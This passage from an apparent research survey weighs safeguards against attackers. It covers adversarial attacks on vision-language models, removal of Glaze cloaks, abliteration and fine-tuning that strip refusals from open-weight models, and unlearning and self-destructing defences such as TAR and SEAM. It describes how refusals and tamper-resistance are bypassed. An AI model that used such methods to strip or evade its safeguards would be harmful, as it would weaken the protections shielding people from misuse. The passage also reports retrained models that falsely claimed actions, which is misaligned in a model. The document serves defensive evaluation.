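| Robust encoder, with further adversarial training of the language model | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The last version kept about three fifths of its accuracy under an attack that reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to zero, but it was five points less accurate on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training of a model with an ordinary encoder reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 36.5%, and the strongest attack still brought it to zero. The robust versions also resisted attempts to make them give a caption chosen by the attacker, which almost always worked on the ordinary model.

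These are the most encouraging results for large models, though 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. They show that an attacker needs a bigger change to do the same harm, but Malik and colleagues measured the model's answers, not how people interpreted the pictures. Other results for robust encoders are mixed. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier methods by training an encoder with full captions instead of class names, and illustrates the gains at a budget of just 2/255. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that robust versions of CLIP, a widely used encoder, did worse than the ordinary version in most tests with naturally varied pictures.

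### When visibility costs the attacker something

If a defender built a model that nobody could fool without obviously changing the picture, its protection would depend on who saw the picture and what they did about it.

| Use | Who sees the picture | What an obvious change costs the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A medical scan that only software reads | Nobody | Nothing, unless someone checks it later |
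| A road sign | Passing drivers | Little, until somebody repairs the sign |
| An upload filter | Viewers who want the forbidden content | Whatever those viewers will not put up with |
| A picture meant to persuade people | The people it has to convince | Possibly all of its value |

If no person looks at a scan, the size of the change doesn't matter. Zhao, Li and colleagues attacked chest scans and got three older commercial models to describe the attacker's chosen picture between 83% and 97% of the time. This shows that medical pictures have no special protection, but it isn't evidence of false diagnoses, because the chosen pictures were not other scans. Someone who wants to defraud an insurer could also easily submit another patient's scan. A clinic would gain more from checking where its files come from, or from having a radiologist look at some of them.

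Many drivers will see stickers on a road sign, but they will usually drive on without reporting it. Visibility helps only if someone reports the sign and the road authority repairs it before a car misreads it. The defender's estimate of L should therefore depend on how long repairs take, not on how large the stickers are.

To get past an upload filter, an attacker only has to stop the model from recognising the content, which is easier than making it report something specific. In tests by Zini and colleagues, attacks aimed at producing a chosen false description succeeded on 2% to 41% of pictures at the 5% budget, depending on the model. When any wrong description would do, attacks succeeded on at least 93% of pictures for every model. A small language model judged whether two descriptions matched, so some of these successes may only be differences in wording.

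People who want the forbidden content will tolerate visible noise, as the viewers of the pirated boxing match did. But if the only way past the filter is to turn the forbidden picture into a picture of something else, the filter has worked. The 727 invalid pictures are evidence that an attack can change the content in this way, and the 1,902 valid ones are evidence that the attacker can usually avoid doing so. A defender of a filter should therefore ask raters whether the altered picture still shows the forbidden thing, not whether it looks clean.

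Visibility matters most when the attacker has to convince people and fool a model with the same picture, such as a fake photograph that must also get past a newsroom's automated checks. To test whether people notice adversarial changes, Zhao, Li and colleagues showed participants 50 pictures, half of them altered, and told them to look for alterations. At 16/255, participants identified 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%.

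Those rates would be of little use to an editor. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 pictures a day, ten of them with an 8/255 perturbation. Staff who did as well as the participants would catch about three of the ten and wrongly flag nearly 700 genuine pictures. They would probably do worse, because most people looking at a photograph are not searching for faint noise. Robust training could help by pushing attackers towards changes large enough for people to notice. To show that it does, a defender would need to find the smallest change that fools the robust model on each picture, then test whether people notice those changes under realistic conditions.

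### Cloaks for artwork

Some artists use adversarial perturbations as a defence. Someone can fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and then produce new ones in the same style. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, adds a faint change, called a cloak, to each picture before the artist publishes it. The cloak makes the features that an image generator's encoder computes from the picture resemble those of a different style. A generator trained on cloaked charcoal portraits, for example, learns something closer to abstract painting, although people still see charcoal portraits.

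The copier now carries out the removal attack, and the claim is that removing the cloak will also spoil the style. In *Glaze* (2023), Shan, Cryan and colleagues tested this with a panel of more than 1,000 artists. They report that Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time under normal conditions, and more than 85% when the copier took countermeasures.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tried stronger countermeasures against Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They used low-effort, ready-made methods, such as adding a little noise to the pictures and then running them through an upscaler, a program that enlarges pictures and fills in detail. People then compared imitations learned from the cleaned pictures with imitations learned from pictures that had never been cloaked. The researchers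 concluded that a copier could easily bypass all three tools. In 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues went further with *LightShed*, a network that learns to recognise cloaked pictures and estimate the cloak so that a copier can subtract it.

The perturbation budget constrains the artist more than the copier. The cloak has to be faint enough for buyers and admirers to accept, while the copier can alter the pictures as much as they like, provided the generator can still learn the style. The copier does not need to recover any single picture faithfully. Small errors that differ from one picture to the next may matter little, because the generator learns what the pictures have in common.

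Tests on commercial models give a rough idea of how well such faint signals survive cleaning. On GPT-4o, the attack by Zhao, Li and colleagues still succeeded 97% of the time after JPEG compression and 72% after light cleaning with a diffusion model. Heavy cleaning, which comes close to regenerating the picture, reduced this to 7%. A cloak serves a different purpose and may not weaken at the same rate, but a copier can try several strengths of cleaning and keep whichever result gives the best imitation.

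Nobody can update a cloak, or a watermark, on pictures already in circulation. A copier who fails today can keep the files and try again with next year's tools, so a test of Glaze against the methods of 2023 is weak evidence of how long the protection will last. Cloaking may still make copying harder for someone who collects pictures in bulk and doesn't bother to clean them. But when someone sets out to imitate a particular artist, the published tests give little reason to expect that removing the cloak will spoil the style.

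## Judging the cost of removing a model's refusals

The developer of an open-weight model publishes all of its weights, whereas an artist who publishes cloaked pictures keeps the originals, so a copier has to guess what the cloak changed. Anyone with the weights can look for the part of the model that makes it refuse and edit it out without retraining, a technique known as *abliteration*. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) notes that suppliers of "uncensored" models advertise the edit as surgical. A defender who relies on degradation loss has to show that the edit also destroys something the attacker needs.

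### Why the edit might do damage

A language model turns text into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The activations for requests a model refuses tend to differ from those for requests it answers along a particular direction in that space. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) compare this to suppressing a reflex without erasing the knowledge it guarded. They also warn that the same network computes both the refusals and the knowledge, so a coarse edit could damage unrelated reasoning.

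The damage from removing the refusal direction depends on how much other information lies along it. Suppose a signal the model needs for arithmetic has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the refusal direction (0 means they are at right angles, and 1 means they point the same way). Removing the refusal direction leaves √(1 − 0.1²), or 99.5%, of the signal's strength. If the similarity were 0.6, only 80% would remain. Later layers may make up for the loss or make the error worse, so this calculation can't predict how many answers will be wrong.

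There is some evidence that refusal overlaps with useful concepts. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) links part of the refusal direction in an early layer to ideas such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, which an attacker who wants instructions would not want to lose. In a late layer, it links the same part to apologies and safety warnings, which the attacker would not need.

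Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for instance because a question has no answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the different kinds of refusal share a large common component but are not identical. With the direction for safety refusals removed, models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in several other groups, such as incomplete or unsupported ones. A broader edit suppressed those refusals too, along with some warnings that an attacker would find useful.

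### Two measurements of the loss

These findings show how damage could occur, but measuring it requires testing the edited models. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four tools on 16 models but had pre-edit scores for only three of them, each edited with three tools. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the nine changes in score ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8.

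Seven of the nine changes were no larger than 1.5 points, within the test's margin of error. The largest loss came when one tool edited Yi-1.5-9B and its score fell from 70.9% to 52.1%, a relative loss of 26.5%. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may overlap inside the model. But the same model scored 72.4% and 70.5% after editing with the other two tools, so the loss was avoidable even if the two do overlap. However, the main comparison gives refusal rates only for the tool that caused the large loss, so the other tools may have done less damage because they changed the model less.

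A year later, Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, used four or five methods to edit each model in five pairs of older and newer releases, producing 42 edited models. Averaged over five tests, their score changes ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

The two studies differ in ways that affect the size of these figures.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Edited models with a score from before the edit | 9 | 42 |
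| Size of those models, in parameters | 7 to 9 billion | 4 to 32 billion |
| What the figures describe | One mathematics test | Average of five tests |
| Choice of edit | Each tool's default settings | Fewest refusals within a limit on how far the model could drift |
| Range of changes | −18.8 to +1.5 points | −4.2 to +0.9 points |

We therefore can't conclude that the damage shrank from 18.8 points to 4.2 in a year. The worst loss in 2025 was 7.3 points when averaged over all three tests that Young used. In 2026, some losses on single tests were also larger than the averages. For example, one edited version of OLMo-2-32B fell 13.2 points in programming. And the edit that damaged Yi-1.5-9B so much caused more than twice the drift that the 2026 limit allowed.

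A small loss of ability also means little if the model still refuses. In the 2026 study, the edited models still refused between 0.6% and 90.1% of 972 harmful requests, according to an automatic judge. Both extremes came from Gemma-4-31B, edited with different methods. The version that refused 0.6% lost at most 4.2 points on average. Young also tried a third method on this model, modified to remove refusals more thoroughly. It lowered the model's scores by an average of 21.4 points, including 53 points on one programming test, and the model still refused about a fifth of the requests. A defender who had tested only that method might have concluded that Gemma-4-31B could not lose its refusals without losing much of its ability.

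Young compared eight edited models that others had already published, and four of them refused less than the best version from the study. For Qwen3.8-27B, the published version refused 1.4% of requests, while the study's best refused 14.0%. These four models' average scores were within a point of the originals'. Because they came from stronger attacks than the study's own, they are the best evidence here of what a competent attacker loses.

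Newer releases were not consistently harder to edit. Young measured difficulty as the share of harmful requests that a model still refused after a fixed amount of searching for a good edit. For methods based on refusal directions, the newer release in a pair had a refusal rate between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older one. For a method that does not look for a direction, the range was from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Some of this variation is due to chance, since a 14-point increase for the latter method on a pair of small Qwen models disappeared when Young repeated the search with a different random start. A model that is harder to edit raises the attacker's cost C or keeps some of its refusals, but neither shows that a successful edit does more damage.

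### A score that misses the damage

Running a full set of tests on every attempted edit would take too long, so editing tools use a quicker estimate of damage, usually first-token divergence. This measures how much the original and edited models differ in the probabilities they give to the first token (a word or part of a word) of their answers to harmless requests. The tools search for an edit that removes many refusals while keeping this divergence low.

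Young found that divergence did not predict how much ability finished edits lost. Over 56 edited models, its rank correlation with the change in test scores was −0.03 (95% interval −0.29 to +0.24), where −1 would mean that higher divergence always went with a larger loss and 0 means no relationship. The search had picked all of these models partly for their low divergence, and this narrower range makes a correlation harder to detect. But anyone who judges a finished edit by the score its tool minimised is also looking at a model picked for a low score, so the finding is still relevant to them.

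The three models from 2025 with known starting scores show the same problem on a small scale. After all three were edited with the tool that damaged Yi-1.5-9B, Mistral-7B had the highest divergence but lost only 0.2 points in mathematics, while DeepSeek-7B had the lowest and lost 4.5. This is probably because an answer to a mathematics problem can begin normally and go wrong a few lines later.

A fuller measure takes complete answers that the original model wrote and asks how probable each word is under the edited model. It is the average, over all the words, of

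log p(word | original model) − log p(word | edited model).

Young calculated this divergence for answers to 350 harmless requests, and its correlation with the change in test scores was −0.48. That accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. A high divergence is a good reason to test a model more closely, but a model with a low one may still be damaged. Neither kind of divergence measures the degradation loss, so a defender can't quote either as a figure for it.

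### Retraining instead of editing

An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared abliteration with two kinds of retraining on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In supervised retraining, the model learns to imitate examples of harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and another model rewards the ones that break the rules most. All three methods brought the models close to the top of a harmful-compliance scale, but their effects on ability differed greatly.

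| Model and test | Original | Abliteration | Reinforcement learning | Supervised retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 83.8% | 84.7% | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| Qwen, programming | 85.4% | 84.8% | 84.1% | 71.3% |
| Qwen, following instructions | 68.9% | 69.5% | 66.8% | 24.9% |
| Llama, mathematics | 76.9% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama, programming | 68.3% | 66.5% | 68.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama, following instructions | 60.3% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 23.6% |

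Supervised retraining left Llama unable to write a single working program in the test. That result gives a defender little support, because an attacker would discard the damaged model and try again. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that they did not match the amount of training between the two kinds of retraining, and that some of the damage may come from how they ran the supervised kind. Stopping it earlier preserved more of the model's ability, but the model also complied less.

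That trade-off does not always hold. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned refusals away with only a small loss of accuracy, although they had taught the model those refusals shortly before. The accuracy loss seen with supervised fine-tuning therefore seems incidental, and it does little to deter attackers who can use another method.

Reinforcement learning caused a small loss of ability. Llama's score fell from 71.7% to 65.4% on a test of common sense and from 55.0% to 45.0% on a test of truthfulness, while Qwen's score for common sense rose. The results for mathematics and programming agree with what Wallace and colleagues found for gpt-oss.

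### Changes that benchmarks miss

The models that Kabir and Tiganj trained by reinforcement learning also became too compliant. Their responses included false reports of actions they had no means of carrying out and invented facts about things that do not exist. On a test with questions about nonexistent things, the share of questions answered as if the things were real rose from 16% to 97% for Llama and from 61% to 99% for Qwen. Abliteration raised this share to 76% for Qwen and lowered it slightly for Llama.

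This is a loss to a novice who can't tell an invented chemical from a real one, but it may not last. A little further training lowered Llama's figure to 2% and Qwen's to 79%, and both models remained almost as willing as before to answer harmful requests. Someone who publishes a retrained model can repair this fault before anyone downloads it.

Fafuła looked for changes in judgement on a task that involves no refusals. Two original models and their abliterated versions read the same reports on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and predicted each week whether the share price would rise or fall, making a total of 21,600 decisions. The abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Gemma became very slightly less confident in its predictions, while Qwen became clearly more confident.

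None of the four models had any skill at predicting prices, so an accuracy test would not have detected the shift. Whether the shift counts as degradation depends on what the attacker wants. It would make no difference to someone who needs a piece of code, but someone who asks whether a risky plan will succeed might get too hopeful an answer. The evidence comes from one task and one researcher, and all the edited models came from the same supplier.

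Fafuła also had to discard an entire run because the supplier had packaged the edited Gemma model with an outdated conversation template, which garbled the model's instructions. Without checking the exact input to each model, Fafuła would have blamed the edit for problems caused by the template. Evaluators who download edited models should make the same check, although an attacker who uses the package unchanged will suffer the damage whatever its cause.

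Abliteration can also affect what a model reports about itself. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim found that removing the refusal direction almost erased the difference between how often models said they had intended their own answers and how often they said so of answers whose openings someone else had written. Few attackers would value that ability, so losing it adds little to the damage that matters to them.

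Some side effects of removing refusals are welcome. In 41 of Young's 42 edited models, refusals of harmless requests also fell significantly. An ordinary user may find the edited version more useful than the original if the original refuses requests such as explaining how to kill a computer process.

### Unwilling or unable

An edited model that gives a bad answer may have lost the skill in the edit or never had it. Carleo and colleagues used a programming task to tell these cases apart. They gave safe Python programs to three sizes of a Qwen coding model and asked for versions with a known kind of database flaw, as material for training software that detects such flaws. Three detection programs checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the programs flagged.

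| Model size, in parameters | Refusals before the edit | Success after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the set of programs | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

After abliteration, refusals were at or near zero for all three sizes, and more than 93% of the code was still valid Python. The smallest model failed at least half the time, but it had hardly refused before the edit, so its failures probably reflect a lack of skill. An evaluator can confirm this by giving the same task to the unedited model. The largest model refused everything before the edit, so it has no such baseline, and the evaluator needs a harmless task that requires the same skill.

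Carleo and colleagues also tested every edited model before using it and repeated any edit that had done too much damage. Their experiment is therefore a fair imitation of what a careful attacker would do, although it covers only one programming language and one kind of flaw.

Harm scores alone cannot make this distinction, because a classifier that looks for harmful content will rate gibberish and evasive answers as safe (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, *INSEP*, 2026). Kabir and Tiganj therefore also checked whether the harmful answers were valid. Their abliterated Qwen model complied with 69% of requests, and 78% of those answers passed the check. The original model complied with 24%, and 84% of its answers passed. The lower pass rate may be a sign of damage, but the original probably answered the milder requests, so the two rates cover different sets of requests. The attacker's gain is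 clearer, since the share of all requests that produced a valid harmful answer rose from 20% to 54%.

### Both tests on an open model

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model and argues that abliteration will spoil it. The 2026 figure most favourable to the developer is the largest average loss, 4.2 points. If the model scored 60% before the edit, that is a relative loss of 7%. Let the undamaged model without refusals be worth 100 to the attacker, and let the edit cost 1. The attacker then gets 93 − 1 = 92, so the defence deters only if the attacker's best alternative is worth at least 92. If that alternative is worth 80, the edit would have to destroy at least 19% of the model's value.

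Removing a model's refusals takes little compute. Young's searches on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters typically took less than an hour and a half on a single data-centre processor.

The outside option for such an attacker is usually an older open model whose refusals somebody has already removed, or a stronger closed model that the attacker can jailbreak. A new release that is no better than these passes the deterrence test, but not because abliteration would damage it. A release that is clearly better will probably fail. Once someone publishes an edited version of a release that failed, that version becomes part of the outside option for the next release, which may pass the test as a result.

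For the sufficiency test, the developer must measure what the edited model can do on tasks close to the harm. If a harmful project needed a success rate of 80% on tasks like the one Carleo and colleagues set, the 3-billion-parameter model would pass the test and the two larger ones would fail. The small model would pass because it lacks the skill, so it would have passed even without refusal training.

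An attacker may also train the model further after removing its refusals. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss, training it on biological tasks with access to a web browser, and on hacking contests in which it could write and run code. A developer who tests only the abliterated model measures what it already knew and misses what an attacker with more money could teach it. The score to compare with H is therefore the best one that an attacker within the assumed budget could reach after both steps.

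## Judging unlearning and models built to fail when retrained

Abliteration works because refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, so that disabling the model's refusals exposes little of it. Developers usually apply unlearning after the main training, and attackers normally try to reverse it by retraining the model on the forbidden subject.

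Claims about unlearning often fail to distinguish between two kinds of damage. The edit itself may make the model worse at other things, which affects everyone who downloads it, including people with no interest in the forbidden subject. Trying to restore the knowledge may then do further damage, which affects only attackers, and only this second kind can deter an attack. A developer can always give attackers less by publishing a worse model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that overwriting the weights with noise would resist tampering very well.

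They removed biosecurity knowledge from Llama 3 8B in several ways, then attacked each resulting model with 26 kinds of retraining. They measured the side effects and how much of the knowledge retraining restored. RMU, a common unlearning method, scrambles the model's activations on text about the forbidden subject. TAR, their own method, also trains the model against simulated attacks. The test questions had four choices, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

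| Method | General knowledge after the edit | Biosecurity after the edit | Biosecurity after retraining, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

RMU had few side effects, but it barely hindered the attackers. After retraining, the RMU model had 88% of the undefended model's biosecurity knowledge, counting only the score above guessing. The TAR model had 22%, but it scored 12.6 points lower on general knowledge for every user. That loss is a drawback for the defender and shouldn't be quoted as evidence that attackers suffer.

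The attacker's shortfall under TAR is knowledge that had not come back by the end of the test, so it isn't damage from retraining either. A longer or better attack might restore more of that knowledge, whereas continuing to attack a defence that ruins the model makes things worse.

### From costly retraining to ruinous retraining

The idea of a model that resists harmful adaptation in this way goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a model that people could adapt to useful tasks but not to a harmful one, and they judged success by an outside option. An attacker should gain nothing by starting from the published model instead of training a new one from random weights. For n examples of the harmful task, they measured

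advantage(n) = best score from the published model − best score from random weights,

where the attacker may try many training settings in both cases. An ideal self-destructing model gives an advantage of zero or less.

Their experiment used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies in which every pronoun was "they" or "their". The useful task was to name the person's profession, and the harmful one was to guess their gender. In each round, the researchers simulated an attacker who retrained the model for a few steps, then adjusted the starting weights so that this attacker would do badly. Simulating 16 steps was enough to hold back test attackers who took up to 1,000 steps and tried 50 combinations of settings. Those attackers did about as well as they would have with random weights. A simpler method, which removed the information without simulating any retraining,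 had no visible effect.

Despite their name, these models only took away the attacker's head start on one task, which made the attack take more effort but did not destroy the model. Random weights are also a poor baseline today, because an attacker can usually download another trained model.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make harmful retraining ruin the model's general ability. Their method, SEAM, needs harmful questions with harmful answers, the same questions with refusals, and ordinary questions with ordinary answers. Training minimises

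L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α L_up(θ) + β L_sd(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, and α and β set the balance between the terms.

- L_ul, the unlearning term, is the negative of the model's error on the harmful answers. Minimising it makes the model worse at producing them, so the attacker has further to go. In practice, the researchers take a logarithm to stop this term from overwhelming the others.
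- L_up, the utility term, is the model's error on the refusals. It teaches the model to refuse and, according to the researchers, protects general ability better than training on ordinary answers would.
- L_sd, the self-destructive term, is the cosine similarity between two gradients, g_a for the harmful answers and g_b for the ordinary ones. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the error fastest, so training moves the opposite way.

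The self-destructive term creates the built-in loss. An attacker who takes a small step of size η on harmful examples changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_a. To a first approximation, the error on ordinary questions then changes by

−η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b).

Harmful retraining raises the error on ordinary questions if the cosine is negative and lowers it if the cosine is positive, in which case the attacker loses nothing. SEAM pushes the cosine towards −1 so that each step towards harmful answers also reduces general ability. When Wang and colleagues left out the term that does this, harmful retraining hardly affected general ability. Removing the unlearning term reduced the damage, and removing the utility term left the model close to guessing before any attack.

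Harmless users lost little in these tests. On Llama 2 7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. People could still retrain the model for ordinary purposes, after which it scored 94.4% on sentiment recognition (94.0% without SEAM) and 17.3% on school mathematics (18.8% without it).

The most demanding test of harmful retraining used kinds of harm that SEAM had not seen in training. The table gives a classifier's harmfulness score, from 0 to 100, for the model's answers, and the model's average on the general tests. The attacks differ only in how far each training step moved the weights.

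| Attack | Harmfulness, undefended | General ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6% | 3.8 | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1 | 51.9% | 11.7 | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2% | 1.5 | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1% | 0.0 | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8% | 0.0 | 33.7% |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 48.9% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The strongest attack lowered the undefended model's score by 5% and the SEAM model's by 48%. If guessing would score about 25% on these tests, the SEAM model lost nearly all its ability to answer them. This is the clearest measured example of damage that affects only the attacker.

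The milder attacks matter more, because an attacker chooses the setting. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its general ability above 30%. By that rule the weakest attack narrowly succeeded, though the model's output was much less harmful than the undefended model's. In the second attack, harmfulness fell to 1.5 while general ability dropped by only three points, so the general collapse can't explain the protection there. Perhaps the model's answers to harmful questions turned into gibberish first, which harm classifiers tend to rate as safe.

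In another test, the attacker mixed harmful examples into ordinary ones. When one example in five was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score reached 76.6 and the SEAM model's reached 9.5. The SEAM model also kept its general ability, so the defence worked here by resisting the attack rather than by self-destruction.

The comparison with an ink tag also has a limit. A shoplifter who sets off the tag ruins the only shirt they have, but an attacker who ruins a model loses some computing time and can start again from the original file. Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model is very hard to repair, but that hardly matters to someone with a backup. Self-destruction therefore deters attackers only if every attack that restores the harmful answers also damages the model. The calculation above covers only small training steps that start from the published weights and use examples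 like the defender's.

### Slow instead of ruinous

TAR makes a more modest claim. It chooses weights that minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ),

where attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, L_TR is low when that attack has failed, and L_retain is low when the model still handles ordinary text as before. Nothing in the formula rewards damage to general ability after an attack. An attacker who gets through has a working model, apart from the side effects that all users share.

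For the biosecurity experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks of 64 steps, then tested the model mostly with attacks of 500. The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When they rewarded a high error for the attacker, the model learned to raise the error sharply in the first few steps, but the simulated attacker then recovered. The simulated attacker made little progress at any stage when they rewarded uncertain answers instead.

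Such a delay belongs in the cost C, which only the first attacker to overcome it bears. The average of 35.2% also obscures differences between attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR less reliably resisted some forms of retraining that need less compute and some unusual settings.

Developers of these defences have tended to overestimate how much retraining their models can resist. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of retraining steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. Newer methods train against stronger simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its method, PATCHER, beats TAR and other defences and withstands four categories of attack designed with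 the defence in mind. It also reports that models keep their general knowledge after retraining. A successful attacker would therefore still have a capable model, so PATCHER's protection, like TAR's, depends on the attack failing.

### Attacks the defences did not anticipate

TAR and SEAM both prepare a model for an attacker who retrains it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two well-known techniques that involve no retraining, one of them abliteration. Across three sets of harmful requests and several model families, attacks of this kind raised success rates against the protected models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

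The high end of that range depends on repeated attempts, because the researchers counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edits produced a harmful answer. When they attacked a SEAM version of Llama 3.1 8B, a single edit chosen in advance worked on 58% of requests in one set, 84% in another and 8% in the third. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, to measure how one such edit affected general knowledge.

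| Version of the model | Before abliteration | After abliteration | Lost to the defence | Lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 68.0% | 67.0% | – | 1.0 points |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 61.5% | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| TAR | 47.4% | 48.4% | 20.6 points | −1.0 points |

After the attack, the SEAM model scores 6.5 points below the original undefended model, but SEAM had already lowered the score by 5.0 points for ordinary users. The attack removed only the other 1.5, or about 2% of the SEAM model's score, which is far too little to deter anyone. For TAR, the attack slightly raised the score. Kuo and colleagues found larger side effects than Wang and colleagues did for SEAM, perhaps because Kuo and colleagues used a newer model and different training examples.

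The result follows from how SEAM works. Harmful retraining triggers the damage by moving the weights in a particular direction, so an edit that moves them in another direction doesn't trigger it. A defence that relies on built-in damage has to cover every route an attacker could take, including edits like this one.

Retraining also worked better against SEAM in these experiments than in the original ones. It succeeded on 73.4% of requests, compared with 76.6% against the undefended model and 50.4% against TAR. These rates don't measure whether the retrained SEAM model was still useful, so they don't show whether self-destruction failed.

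Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training. In one comparison, this lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% on an otherwise undefended model but did nothing against retraining. Adding it to TAR gave success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for retraining, the best combination they found. A defender can keep adding attacks to the simulation, but only ones that somebody has already thought of.

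### Counting only attacks that leave a useful model

A test of self-destruction has to check whether an attack both restores harmful answers and leaves the model capable. Hossain and colleagues check both in TamperBench. They count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, falls by no more than 10% in relative terms. Among those attacks, they report the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

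The limit changes the test results. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful-looking answers without the limit, one form of retraining cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. An evaluator who looked only at compliance would call the attack a complete success, although the attacker would be left with a model that had very little knowledge.

With the limit in place, they ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. At least one attack succeeded on each model, and each model's highest average StrongREJECT score was above 0.74 out of 1. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

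In the deterrence inequality, the 10% limit is the largest share of the model's value that an attack can destroy. If the attack also costs almost nothing, the defence deters only attackers whose outside option is worth at least 90% of the undamaged model. This uses MMLU-Pro as a rough measure of value. Each score comes from a sample of 560 questions, so for a model that scores about 45%, the margin of error is around four points, nearly as large as the permitted loss.

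TamperBench also measures an attack's damage relative to the defended model's score before the attack. This separates the attack's damage from the defence's side effects, but an attack can then count as successful on a model that the defence had already damaged. TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score on Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. About 8 percentage points of that fall came from answers in the wrong format. Two other defences cut Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still gave answers that StrongREJECT rated as harmful. Many of those answers may have been useless, so an evaluator should also compare the attacked model with the undefended original.

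Hossain and colleagues tested SDD but not SEAM. SDD aims to make harmful retraining produce poor answers, but on two of the three models the average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level. Defences did better against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against such an attack, the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Against the full attack, no version of either of the two defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82.

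### Removing one skill and keeping its neighbours

Many of these defences protect refusal and leave the knowledge in place. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, returned to removing the capability itself. They wanted a method that developers could apply to a finished model after a safety test found a dangerous skill in it. The removal had to survive retraining and abliteration and spare related skills. They tested methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, such as facts about capital cities and the ability to program in Perl. None of the methods they tested met all the requirements.

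The attempt to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B shows a trade-off between limiting side effects and making unlearning durable. The researchers wanted the model to lose Perl but keep Python and Bash. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, Perl ability declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the right point. In three of five new runs, Bash ability fell by more than the permitted amount before Perl ability had fallen far enough. Adding Bash to the material the model was meant to retain did not help, and all five further runs damaged Bash first.

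Editing a single layer did less damage than the broad edits, which hurt ordinary users. All five single-layer runs reached the target without excessive damage to the other languages, but training on eight examples was then enough to recover at least half of the lost Perl ability, so these edits hardly delayed an attacker.

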